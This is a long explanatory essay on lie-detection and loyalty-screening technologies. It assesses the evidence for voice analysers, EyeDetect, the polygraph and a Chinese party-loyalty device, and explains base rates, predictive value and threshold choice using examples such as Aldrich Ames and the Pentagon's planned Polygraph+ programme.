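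Two teams then used LVA on the recordings without knowing which were lies. One team was made up of Florida scientists certified by the distributor, and the other was two experienced instructors whom the manufacturer had chosen. Both teams caught 47% of the lies, but the scientists also flagged 50% of the truthful statements and the instructors flagged 55%. The instructors did best on the comparison between the most stressful lies and the calmest truths, where they caught 52% of the lies and flagged 40% of the truths.

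A maker could object that laboratory stress is too weak, so the program had nothing to detect. Harnsberger and colleagues answer that a sensitive program would then have found little deception or stress in any recording, but LVA flagged about half of the truthful ones. This is a good answer to the objection, although it can't show how LVA would do in a real interrogation.

The same group tested the older product in *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008), again with examiners from the manufacturer. In a 2006 report on both products, Hollien and Harnsberger concluded that neither was sensitive to deception or stress. The Florida tests are not independent of each other, because they came from one laboratory and used similar recordings. The jail study is a much better check on them, because it had different researchers, speakers and lies, and used different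 evidence to establish who had lied.

Supporters of voice analysis have often dismissed negative studies as the work of the polygraph industry. That suspicion has some basis, since the Defense Department's polygraph institute ran several of the early tests and polygraph associations have lobbied states to ban voice analysers. A 2005 conference paper by Hopkins and colleagues offers some support for the technology, reporting that five voice programs averaged about 68% accuracy on recordings from 56 criminal cases. But Damphousse and colleagues found only two studies suggesting that the programs might detect deception, and neither had been peer reviewed.

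In 2013 another team, Horvath, McCloughan and colleagues, tested LVA on recordings of police questioning in *Accuracy of Auditors' and Layered Voice Analysis LVA Operators' Judgments of Truth*. The science blogger Neuroskeptic presented the result as a further failure in *More Bad News For Voice "Lie Detection"*.

Sales claims have changed little in response. Language Log's *More deceptive statements about Voice Stress Analysis* discusses an article that credited CVSA with more than 95% accuracy, citing unidentified "independent research". ADO Tech promotes LVA as "research-backed" and unaffected by culture, gender, age or language. In 2025 Criminal Legal News reported that California prison officials had dismissed a prisoner's complaint after a CVSA examiner found signs of deceit in his voice.

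### A critical paper goes offline

Through its lawyers, Nemesysco complained to the publisher, Equinox, that Eriksson and Lacerda's article was defamatory and contained many inaccuracies. Equinox removed the article from its website in December 2008. It accepted that the journal should have invited Liberman and Nemesysco to comment before publication, and it agreed to print a letter setting out their objections. Equinox did not say in its note that the findings were wrong.

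The company also warned the two researchers that it might sue them for libel if they kept writing about the subject, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Lies, libel and layered voice analysis* (2009). In an interview quoted in Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Swedish researchers silenced by English law* (2010), Lacerda said he had expected a reply "in the academic literature, not in court".

Nemesysco had some grounds for complaint, since the article called the products charlatanry and questioned Liberman's background as well as the software. But readers can check the article's technical claims against the patent. If the count of thorns rises with emotional stress, the company could publish an experiment that shows it. Threatening to sue may discourage other researchers from testing a product, and then the shortage of negative results would be little evidence of how well it works.

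### EyeDetect

EyeDetect, from the Utah company Converus, has a better scientific basis than LVA but much less independent testing. The person being tested reads statements about possible wrongdoing on a screen and marks each one true or false, while an infrared camera records pupil size and eye movements. Software compares the responses to different groups of statements and produces a credibility score from 1 (least credible) to 99.

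The theory is that lying takes mental effort, which widens the pupils. In the developers' early mock-crime experiments, guilty people's pupils widened more at the statements they answered falsely. Guilty people also spent less time reading and rereading those statements, perhaps because they were trying not to seem hesitant. A formula that combined the measures classified about 85% of participants correctly. Another experiment at the University of Utah, where researchers developed the test, reached 86.3% with one arrangement of the statements and 83.3% with another. But the researchers used four eye measures for the first arrangement and two for the second, so the figures do not show how well one fixed formula would work in both.

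Converus claims 90% accuracy for EyeDetect+, a newer version that adds polygraph measures such as heart rate. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University who studies lie detection, told The Intercept that lying is not always harder than telling the truth. A person who is asked what they did exactly a year ago may find it easier to invent an answer than to remember. Russ Warner of Converus replied that if bodily changes were unrelated to deception, no test could separate liars from truthful people. That is correct, but a test based on bodily changes could still flag truthful people who have to think hard.

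Most of the evidence on the ocular-motor deception test comes from people connected with it. John Kircher, who helped invent the test, is chief scientist at Converus, the company behind it. In *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* (2016), Kircher and Raskin disclose financial interests in Converus and a university-approved plan for managing any conflicts. Kircher also co-wrote a 2019 paper on the test in the journal of the American Polygraph Association. These ties don't make the results wrong, and inventors have to run the first tests of most new devices. But two successes from the same laboratory belong somewhere below the top row of the table of repeated studies, because the researchers may share habits, materials and hopes for the outcome.

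In 2020, a member of Converus's advisory board told *MIT Technology Review* that he found the company's system interesting but did not use it, because the database was "still relatively small" and came "mostly from one laboratory". He said he would be reluctant to use it in the field until other people had replicated the results.

Warner told The Intercept that the company had not tested EyeDetect for every use but had shown that it works across ages, genders, languages and cultures. He also cited a study of more than 300 people that found no significant difference between eye responses in the laboratory and in the field. This is relevant, but similar eye responses do not establish similar accuracy. Measuring accuracy in the field requires knowing who was lying. A study can also miss a real difference if responses vary a lot from person to person.

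The US government has paid for tests outside the company. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, the Defense Department's National Center for Credibility Assessment had begun trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency by 2022. Tests on staff in specialised training gave mixed results. The centre then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new, government-owned scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million in the 2023 budget. Later plans included field trials by Texas A&M University, which would test a different population from Oak Ridge's on issues relevant to the Mexican border.

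"Mixed" could mean that accuracy was mediocre throughout, or that the test worked on some questions and failed on others, so readers still need the sensitivity and specificity. If the new algorithm succeeds in the trials, that will support the idea that eye responses reveal deception, but it won't be evidence that the software Converus sells is accurate.

The budget for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, still provided for collecting EyeDetect data at one or more field sites but listed no new money for the project. The agency in charge told Biometric Update that it expected to give the results to decision-makers. When Warner spoke to The Intercept, federal rules still allowed only the polygraph for official lie detection. Converus had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on lobbying, which Warner said was meant to change those rules. The Pentagon's newer plan for an AI polygraph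 is a separate programme.

### What outsiders cannot check

The Oklahoma and Florida teams could run their tests without seeing the code, but they needed the companies' cooperation because the makers of both voice products sold them only to police and government agencies and required buyers to take a course. Companies that restrict access this way can choose who tests their products.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to use. Harnsberger and colleagues could not work out from the manual which voice features LVA analysed, so they could report that the program had failed but not whether the fault lay in the recording, the measurements or the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell how much a new version differs from the one that failed. If a company says it has fixed the problem, researchers may have to repeat their tests from the beginning while customers keep using the product.

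When a company keeps its data secret, outsiders can't repeat the analysis. They can't check whether the developers left out participants whose results didn't fit, as may have happened with the thermal camera, or whether data leakage inflated the accuracy. They also can't find out how many unsuccessful studies the company ran, so two published successes may be little evidence that the method works. VibraImage's makers cite examinations of 100,000 people, but no outsider has seen the data.

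Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, since a competitor could copy published code and a guilty person could study it for ways to pass. But a company could still lend a fixed version of its software to an independent laboratory and agree that the laboratory will publish the results whatever they are. Converus and the voice companies could also test their programs on recordings that other people have collected. Damphousse and colleagues offered other researchers the audio from the jail, together with the evidence of who had lied, so anyone with an improved voice analyser could test it without interviewing another 319 prisoners.

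## Turn error rates into decisions about individuals

Even if several independent teams confirm a test's accuracy, an agency still has to decide what to do about an employee who fails it. The positive predictive value is the probability that someone who fails is guilty. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of the tested group who are guilty.

If the base rate is *b* and the test has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, a share *bs* of the group are guilty and fail, and a share (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) are innocent and fail. Bayes' rule then gives:

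Positive predictive value = *bs* ÷ [*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council did this calculation for two imaginary groups of 10,000 people: the staff of a national laboratory, ten of whom are spies, and criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. Both groups take the same test, which has an AUC of 0.90, a little better than the typical result in the accuracy studies the council reviewed. The table shows the results at three thresholds.

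| Share of guilty people the test catches | Employees who fail | Chance that an employee who fails is a spy | Suspects who fail | Chance that a suspect who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (sensitive) | 8 spies, 1,598 loyal | 0.5% | 4,000 guilty, 800 innocent | 83% |
| 50% | 5 spies, 340 loyal | 1.4% | 2,500 guilty, 170 innocent | 94% |
| 20% (strict) | 2 spies, 39 loyal | 4.9% | 1,000 guilty, 19 innocent | 98% |

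At the sensitive setting, about one in 200 employees who fail is a spy, while five in six suspects who fail are guilty, even though the test has the same error rates in both groups. A detective could reasonably use the test to choose whom to investigate first, but a security officer who assumed that everyone who failed was a spy would be wrong about 1,598 of 1,606 people.

The real trade-off is probably worse. According to the National Research Council, a test with an AUC of 0.80 would flag about 3,600 loyal employees to catch the same eight spies. Nobody knows how many spies a laboratory employs, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Even with 100 spies instead of ten, only about one in 21 people who failed at the sensitive setting would be a spy.

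The base rate can also be very low when investigators are looking into a known incident. In 2026 the Pentagon ran a sweeping series of polygraph tests to find a leaker (Schneid, 2026, *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*). Examiners can ask specific questions about a leak, which may make the test more accurate. But if one person in 1,000 was responsible, someone who failed the council's imaginary test at the sensitive setting would again have only a 0.5% chance of being the leaker. If computer records had first narrowed the search to ten people, including the leaker, someone who failed would have about a 36% chance.

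### Choosing a threshold

The AUC is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the three rows of the table are three points on one such curve. Depending on the threshold, the test catches 80% of guilty people while flagging 16% of innocent ones, 50% while flagging 3.4%, or 20% while flagging 0.4%. Changing the threshold only moves the test along this curve. To catch more guilty people without flagging more innocent ones, the agency needs a more accurate test, with less overlap between the two groups' scores.

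The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the odds against an employee being a spy are 999 to 1, and the agency considers missing a spy 100 times as harmful as suspending a loyal employee. To minimise expected harm, the agency should flag only people whose scores are at least about ten times as likely to come from a spy as from a loyal employee (999 ÷ 100). The National Research Council sets out this standard rule in an appendix. If suspects are as likely to be guilty as innocent and both mistakes are equally harmful, a score only slightly more likely to come from a guilty person is enough. An agency with very few spies should therefore usually choose a strict threshold, even though most of the spies will pass. The council did not recommend this calculation for real screening programmes, because nobody has a common scale for comparing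 an undetected spy with lost careers and low morale.

Examiners may also apply different thresholds without realising it. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters read the same 30 charts and rated, on an eight-category scale, how confident they were that each person was guilty. If they had all used the same cutoff on that scale to call people deceptive, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%. Examiners told the council's committee that they could influence how strongly people react. An examiner who does this can make more people fail, as a lower threshold would, while appearing to follow the official scoring rule.

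### How strong the evidence would have to be

The likelihood ratio of a failed test is the share of guilty people who fail divided by the share of innocent people who fail. At the sensitive setting it is 5 (0.80 ÷ 0.16), so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by five. A suspect's odds rise from 1:1 to 5:1, and an employee's from 1:999 to only 5:999. At the strict setting the ratio is about 51, so failing is much stronger evidence of guilt, but few spies fail.

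An agency can also start from the positive predictive value it wants and work out the likelihood ratio the test needs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) does this for tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, but the formula applies to any test that either flags a person or does not. If *p* is the desired positive predictive value and *b* is the base rate, the likelihood ratio must be at least [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*].

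| Base rate | Ratio needed for half of the flagged people to be guilty | Ratio needed for nine in ten to be guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 81 |
| 1% | 99 | 891 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 8,991 |

Pollanen also proves that developers can't solve this problem by rescaling the scores. Converting a raw score into a realistic probability of guilt makes it easier to understand, but if the conversion keeps everyone in the same order, the test separates guilty from innocent people no better than before.

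Suppose the laboratory wants to catch eight of the ten spies with no more than eight false alarms. At most 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees (0.08%) can fail the test, so specificity must reach 99.92%, compared with 84% at the sensitive setting. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, as the council assumes in its calculations, the imaginary test would catch only about one of the ten spies with a threshold that strict. To catch eight at that specificity, it would need an AUC of about 0.998. Proving that a real test was this accurate would take a very large study.

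### Why 99.5% correct can be a bad result

At the strict setting, the test gives the right result for 9,953 of the 10,000 employees, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.5% accurate even though it misses eight of the ten spies. An agency that tested nobody and assumed everyone was loyal would be right about 9,990 employees, or 99.9%.

The percentage of correct results also depends on who takes the test. As the threshold becomes stricter, this percentage rises from 84% to 97% and then 99.5% among the employees, but falls from 82% to 73% and then 60% among the suspects. A buyer could not judge the test from only one of these figures.

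Passing the strict test is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it only reduces the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the council's committee found that many officials in several agencies believed passing a polygraph clears someone of suspicion.

The FBI tested staff after discovering that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy. In April 2002 its director said that fewer than 1% of 700 people had unresolved results. The council calculates that if nearly all staff are loyal, a test that flags only 1% of them catches 30% of spies with an AUC of 0.90 and 13% with an AUC of 0.80. If results were independent, a spy who took such a test three times would have a 34% chance of passing every time with an AUC of 0.90 and a 66% chance with an AUC of 0.80.

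### When a second test helps

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for cancer. Mammograms and blood tests for prostate cancer flag many healthy people, but doctors can follow them with a biopsy, which is much more accurate. According to the National Research Council, doctors only occasionally use imperfect tests to screen for very rare conditions, and when they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph appears to be or a more accurate follow-up test is available. *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003) reports that in field screening the polygraph had a sensitivity of 59%, compared with 79% for medical tests. But medicine's larger advantage is probably the follow-up test, because most positive results from a test with 79% sensitivity would still be false alarms if the condition were rare enough.

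Suppose the laboratory gives everyone who failed at the sensitive setting a second test with the same error rates, and suspects only those who fail both. If the errors are independent, about 6.4 of the eight spies and 256 of the 1,598 loyal employees fail again. A person who fails both tests then has a 2.4% chance of being a spy, or about 1 in 41. That is about five times the chance after one test, but the laboratory misses more spies.

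Errors on the two tests are unlikely to be independent, because a loyal employee who fears being disbelieved may fail both times. If half of the loyal employees who fail the first test also fail the second, the chance that a person who fails both is a spy is only about 1 in 126. If all of them do, the second test clears no innocent person. Switching from a polygraph to an eye tracker or voice analyser would not help much if both devices responded to the same fear.

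Requiring still more failures has diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes this pattern for surveillance systems that act only after several flags. At first, requiring more flags mainly removes false alarms, but eventually the system also misses many more of its targets, and its positive predictive value improves more slowly.

If the laboratory instead flagged everyone who failed either of two independent tests, it would catch 9.6 of the ten spies on average but also flag 2,941 loyal employees. According to Sternstein, critics of using AI to judge trustworthiness from voices and faces argue that it will compound errors. This could easily happen if an agency treated each new score as a separate reason for suspicion.

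The most promising follow-up is an ordinary investigation of things like an employee's finances, travel and computer use, because those records do not depend on bodily reactions to questions. The National Research Council advises agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. But at the sensitive setting, the laboratory would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the council knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph to narrow the group first.

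Employees can also suffer before anyone makes a formal decision. Department of Energy rules forbid action against an employee solely because of a polygraph result. But at the CIA, a commission headed by the former FBI director William Webster found that "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases" had once left officers suspended in practice, sometimes for years.

### How much a polygraph result adds

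Honts and colleagues argue that the comparison question test (CQT) is useful because its result changes the probability of guilt much more than an ordinary person's judgment does. They measure this by "information gain", which *Information Gain of the Directed Lie Screening Test* (Handler, Honts and Nelson) defines as the improvement over relying on the base rate alone. In practice, it is the difference between the probability of guilt before and after the result. The figures below come from 11 studies whose accuracy was near the middle of the range in the review by Honts and colleagues.

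| Situation | Probability of guilt before the test | After a "deceptive" result | After a "truthful" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suspects, one of whom is guilty | 33% | 70% | 5% |
| People charged with crimes in US state courts | 66% | 90% | 19% |

The second row treats the 2006 conviction rate as the rate of guilt. In both situations, an untrained person's judgment would change the probability by only four to six percentage points. Honts and colleagues found that a "deceptive" result added significantly more information than such a judgment at every base rate from 1% to 93%, and a "truthful" result did so from 5% to 99%.

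For the council's hypothetical test at the sensitive setting, a "deceptive" result raises the probability of guilt most when about 31% of the people tested are guilty, far above any plausible proportion of spies. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) identifies a similar turning point for medical screening tests, below which the positive predictive value starts to fall faster than the base rate.

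If the accuracy studies are right, a detective with three suspects, one of whom is guilty, learns a lot from a CQT, but three in ten people with a "deceptive" result would still be innocent. If only 1% of the people tested are guilty, a "deceptive" result is much more informative than an untrained person's judgment, but it raises the probability of guilt to only about 4.5%.

The test would be unsuitable for finding spies even if it were as accurate as the reviewers estimated. They calculated an average sensitivity of 87.9% and specificity of 84.3%, though they consider these averages suspect because the studies used different scoring rules. In the example with ten spies, about nine spies and 1,568 loyal employees would fail at those rates, so about 1 in 180 people who failed would be a spy. The review excluded broad tests of job applicants, so it is not evidence that such tests are accurate.

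Supporters' studies of screening are also less favourable. In *Information Gain of Psychophysiological Detection of Deception in Forensic and Screening Settings*, Honts and Schweinle (2009) found that only "deceptive" results provided useful information at the low base rates typical of screening. In *Information Gain of the Relevant-Irrelevant Test*, Honts and Handler studied the older format that compares responses to accusations and neutral questions. Some agencies still use it to screen applicants and federal employees. They found that a "deceptive" result added no significant information beyond what professionals could judge without a polygraph.

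To apply any of these figures to one person, an investigator needs a reasonable estimate of the probability of guilt before the test. The test result must also add information that the evidence behind that estimate doesn't already contain. If the examiner read the case file and let it influence how they scored the chart, combining the file with the result would count the same evidence twice.

The investigator must then decide whether the final probability justifies the action. Pollanen uses legal standards of proof for comparison. The lowest, "more likely than not", means a probability above 50%, while "clear and convincing evidence" requires substantially more. The suspect with a 70% probability of guilt would meet the lower standard, but a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence. The employee with a 0.5% probability of being a spy is far below both standards, although even that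 small chance might justify a discreet check of computer records. An agency might accept weaker evidence when turning away applicants, since it has not yet trained them or given them secrets. But if one applicant in 1,000 were a spy, the agency would reject about 200 loyal people for every spy it kept out.

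## Judge a claim to measure loyalty

The ten spies at the imaginary laboratory had each done something definite that an investigator might one day discover. Employers and governments often want to know whether a person is loyal, which is vaguer. Someone can despise the government without ever leaking a document, and a colleague who feels patriotic can still sell secrets. Whether a loyalty test should flag the first person or the second depends on how its makers define loyalty.

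### Four meanings of loyalty

| Meaning | Example of a claim | What could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeling | "She is devoted to the party" | Anonymous surveys, or what she says and does when she thinks nobody will report it | No record settles what one person feels |
| Attention to approved material | "She followed the lecture" | A quiz afterwards, or a recording of where she looked | Opponents can pay attention too |
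| Past conduct | "She has never given secrets to a foreign service" | Computer logs, bank records, intercepted messages | An undiscovered spy looks innocent |
| Future conduct | "She will not betray us" | The same records, years later | Betrayal is rare, and the employer's own decisions affect whether it happens |

The claim also has to specify whom or what the person is loyal to. An officer who tells a reporter that weapons stocks are running low may be disloyal to the defence secretary but consider the leak a duty to the country. Sensor readings can't establish which of those loyalties matters.

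Feelings are the hardest to check, because people who live under a government that punishes dissent have good reason to hide them. Survey researchers can partly solve this problem with a list experiment. They show a random half of respondents three harmless statements, show the other half the same three plus "I support the party", and ask everyone only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement, although no one has revealed their own answer. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of their respondents expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments gave estimates of between 50% and 70%. A developer could use such a survey to check whether a loyalty detector gives roughly the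 right average for a large group, but not whether it is right about any one member.

### Party lessons in Hefei

On 30 June 2022 the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in eastern China, posted a video about a new device on Weibo. In it, a researcher sits in front of a screen, takes a test and receives a score. The post soon disappeared, but Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* quotes a text summary that survived on the Internet Archive. The device combines facial expressions, EEG and skin conductance to assess "levels of concentration, recognition and mastery of ideological and political education". It was also supposed to measure how far people feel grateful to the party and follow its lead.

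Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* describes one score for "learning attentiveness" and another for "emotional identification". The institute said that 43 party members on the research team had taken party lessons while the software monitored them.

Some of this is plausible. EEG can show whether someone is alert or dozing, and certain brain rhythms change when a person concentrates on a picture. Skin conductance rises with arousal. The institute also said that organisers could use the data to improve their lessons. A device that detected boredom might help them do so, although a short quiz would measure mastery more directly and cheaply. The claim to measure "emotional identification" is less plausible, because people with opposite attitudes can give the same signals.

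| Viewer | Attention | Arousal | Attitude to the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keen new member, moved by the film | High | High | Loyal |
| A veteran who has heard the lesson twenty times | Low | Low | Loyal |
| A secret opponent, angered by the film | High | High | Hostile |
| A member who is afraid of what the device will show | High | High | Either |

A device that counted attention and arousal as loyalty would pass an opponent angered by the film and fail a loyal veteran bored by it. The camera would not solve this, because a scowl is an unreliable sign of anger and an opponent who knows about the camera has good reason to look pleased. At best, facial expressions would hint at whether someone liked the film. That doesn't establish loyalty, since an opponent might like a well-made film that a loyal member finds dreadful.

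Testing the 43 participants could not show that the device measured loyalty, because all of them belonged to the party and worked on the project. There is no mention of a comparison group of known opponents, without which nobody can calculate how many disloyal people the device would miss. High scores could reflect loyalty, but also attention or the wish to do well in front of colleagues. A simple check would have been to show the same people an equally absorbing film about volcanoes. If their "emotional identification" scores were just as high, the scores would not be measuring loyalty to the party.

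The only public evidence that the device measures loyalty is the institute's description of it, because no study behind the device is publicly available. Outsiders do not know how the software turns the recordings into scores, what examples its developers trained it on, where they set the threshold or how often it is wrong. Biometric Update concluded that nobody could analyse the device's effectiveness. When Radio Free Asia rang the institute, it reached only a recorded message.

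### Simulated spies

American security agencies have screened staff for decades, mostly by asking about past conduct, which is a better target than feelings. The Test of Espionage and Sabotage led 85 Department of Energy employees to admit minor lapses. The Defense Department's polygraph institute ran three experiments in the 1990s to validate and extend the test. Some participants committed a staged offence and then denied it, while the others committed no offence.

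Only one of the three experiments met the National Research Council's minimum standards. Its results were good, with an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 78%. But all three experiments shared a flaw that made the test look better than it was. The researchers told guilty participants to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so the examiner learned at once whether a verdict of "deceptive" was right. If the person did not confess, the examiner asked questions to find another explanation for the reaction, and the researchers dropped some truthful people from the study because of those explanations. Nobody looked for similar reasons to drop guilty people who had failed the test.

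The effect can be large. Suppose 30 of 100 truthful participants fail, so specificity is 70%. If the examiners explain ten of these failures and the researchers drop those ten participants, 20 of the remaining 90 have failed and the reported specificity is 78%. Real employees who fail for an innocent reason can't be excluded so easily.

In 1989, Barland, Honts and Barger reported three other experiments with worse results. In the first, examiners failed to identify 66% of the guilty participants, though their questions and methods varied. In the second, they identified more of the guilty but had little success determining which offence each person had committed. Two of the polygraph institute's studies had the same problem, while two studies by other researchers had better results.

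Such mistakes matter because examiners normally ask more about whichever question seemed to provoke a reaction. The National Research Council points out that if they can't tell which answer was false, they might as well choose the question at random. If a spy reacts to the question about espionage but the examiner follows up on the one about foreign contacts, the spy could admit to an undeclared dinner with a diplomat and be cleared. This could have happened behind some of the department's 85 admissions of minor lapses, although nothing suggests that it did.

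Simulated spies are also easier to test than real employees, because they know they have committed one particular act and are lying about it. Real employees may be unsure what counts as a lapse. A question such as "Have you ever mishandled classified information?" is also almost as general as the comparison questions about past misdeeds, so guilty and innocent people may react to both kinds of question in much the same way.

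The council knew of only one study with results from real screening, and it did not meet the minimum standards. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill reported in 1998 on 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The AUC was 0.81, clearly better than chance but in the bottom quarter of the studies the council used. The examiners judged the charts by overall impression, so other examiners might have done better or worse. The questions concerned criminal and traffic convictions, bankruptcy and marijuana use in the past month. Court files and drug tests can check answers to questions like these, so screening can be studied, but an applicant who lies about a bankruptcy may still be loyal.

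### Aldrich Ames passes twice

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He passed routine polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. By then the Soviet authorities had executed several CIA sources he had betrayed. Ames later said that he had asked the KGB for advice about the polygraph, and that they told him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner.

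The Ames case is weaker evidence against the polygraph than it seems, though critics often cite it as proof that the test does not work. If errors on the two tests were independent, a test that catches 80% of spies would miss the same spy twice 4% of the time, and one that catches half of them would do so 25% of the time. If Ames were a fair sample of spies, his two passes would therefore be about six times as likely with the less accurate test. But he is not a fair sample, because a spy who confesses during a hiring test never becomes notorious, while one who passes may spend years doing damage. A list of famous spies will therefore include too many who beat the polygraph. It will also leave out spies who passed and were never caught, so it could mislead in the other direction as well.

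Polygraphs have also flagged real spies. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer who spied for Moscow, showed signs of deception on a routine polygraph in 1995. The result helped draw investigators' attention to him, and the FBI arrested him the following year. For the same reasons, one success and one failure don't give a sensitivity of 50%.

The Ames case does refute the belief that passing the test clears someone. His finances were the better clue, since he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. He said he had started spying because he was in debt, so even a perfect measure of how he felt about the United States might not have identified him.

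Research gives little support to the idea that people like Ames pass polygraph tests because they have no conscience. In the three studies that the National Research Council cites, examiners detected lies by psychopaths about as well as lies by other people. Those studies were about specific incidents, and they may have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

How often a person's skin conductance changes spontaneously may affect the result more than conscience does. Waid and Orne found in 1980 that people whose skin conductance seldom changes spontaneously were harder to catch in a concealed information test, and that innocent people whose skin conductance changes often were more likely to fail. They measured only skin conductance, and a later government study of the comparison question test found no such relationship. If Waid and Orne were right, an agency that hired by polygraph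 would be selecting staff partly for stable skin conductance.

### Applicants who leave no outcome

Agencies also use the polygraph to decide whom to hire, so they treat the result as a forecast of how applicants will behave. Checking that forecast would require comparing applicants' scores with what they did over the following years. None of the seven screening studies that the National Research Council discusses in detail did this; they examined lies that people told during the test. Two simulated tests of job applicants, but they were small pilot studies and their accuracy was again in the bottom quarter.

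Even an agency with perfect records would struggle to fill the gap, because it does not hire the people who fail the test. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the agency rejects the 2,000 who fail, and four of the 8,000 it hires later betray secrets.

| | If the test is useless | If the test catches 80% of future traitors |
|---|---|---|
| Traitors among the 8,000 hired | 4 | 4 |
| People among the 2,000 rejected who would have become traitors | 1 | 16 |

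The agency can observe only the first row, which is the same in both cases. Its officials could conclude from the four traitors that the test had kept out sixteen others, or that it had wrongly turned away 1,999 loyal people to stop one traitor, and the files would be consistent with either conclusion. To find out which was true, the agency would have to seal some applicants' test results, hire those applicants on other grounds and wait to see how many betrayed it. Few security officers would agree to that, and because betrayal is so rare, they would need to wait a long time or hire a great many people.

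The missing outcomes can also hide unfairness. In a set of 1,141 tests from Defense Department training classes, truthful Black examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. The two groups had only 81 and 320 people, respectively, no full report exists, and a separate sample of 375 tests showed no difference in accuracy. But the instructors could see the pattern because they knew who had told the truth. If the same thing happened in hiring, the employer would not see it, because it would reject the applicants who failed and never learn which of them were loyal.

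### The Pentagon's new polygraph

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the US government, wants to modernise the polygraph under the name Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. Stanciuc reports that the agency asked for $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the following four years, a total of $30.3 million. The money would pay for contactless sensing and software that scores the results. The agency would use the tools to vet staff and detect "insider threats".

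The Pentagon has not said which sensors it will use, but it chose two companies to build prototypes in 2023. According to one of them, Presage Technologies, an ordinary camera is enough to measure someone's pulse and breathing. The other, Altec Research, has a prototype that monitors the activity of the pores, the temperature of the face and the movements of the head.

Sternstein reported that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon was also preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from people's writing, voices and faces. After *Defense News* asked about critics' objections, the agency replied that its active research does not include generative AI, large language models, the coding of facial expressions or the analysis of voices, but that it would keep monitoring such technologies. It did not address another item in the Pentagon's slides, models that look for "deceptive speech" in what people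 say and write. The exclusions also do not seem to cover cameras that read a pulse or temperature from someone's face, since these do not assess expressions. The agency has given up, at least for now, some of the methods with the weakest scientific support, but it has not published evidence that the remaining ones can find an insider threat.

Congress has not approved the money. The House passed its version of the annual defence policy bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, but the funds come from a separate appropriations bill. Neither chamber had finished the year's spending bills by 30 November, according to Trapnell (2026) in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. A stopgap that keeps agencies running at existing funding levels expires on 11 December. On 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine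 another stopgap with the defence policy bill, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. A new programme would normally have to wait for a full-year budget. It may then attract little debate, because $6.42 million is a tiny part of the $1.07 trillion recommended in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

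The Pentagon has been using the existing polygraph to look for people who talk to reporters. It began testing senior officers and officials in 2025 but dropped that programme within weeks, according to Salon's *Pentagon ends lie detector sweep as Hegseth faces leak probe* (2025). In September 2026 *The New York Times* reported that investigators had tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which advises the country's top military leaders, after news coverage of depleted weapons stocks in the war with Iran. A Pentagon spokesperson defended the tests, saying that "securing classified information is critical" to national security, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*.

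A leak is a definite past act, so these tests have a better basis than a general test of loyalty. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, concluded in 2008 that the polygraph can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance" when the questions concern a specific incident. But if exactly one of the 50 officers was the leaker, the imaginary test from the example of the laboratory with ten spies would flag about eight innocent officers at its sensitive setting, and probably the guilty one. An officer who failed would have about a 9% chance of being the leaker. That might justify checking the officer's phone records, but not ending their career.

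JASON was much more sceptical about the other things the Pentagon now hopes to do. According to Aftergood (2021), in *Quest for Truth*, the panel considered the polygraph useless for screening and for remote use. It reviewed laser measurement of the heartbeat, radar, thermal cameras and eye tracking, found most of them unproven for detecting deception and considered none mature. It also found no scientific evidence that anyone could infer future behaviour, including intent. That finding did not depend on the quality of the cameras, which have improved in the eighteen years since.

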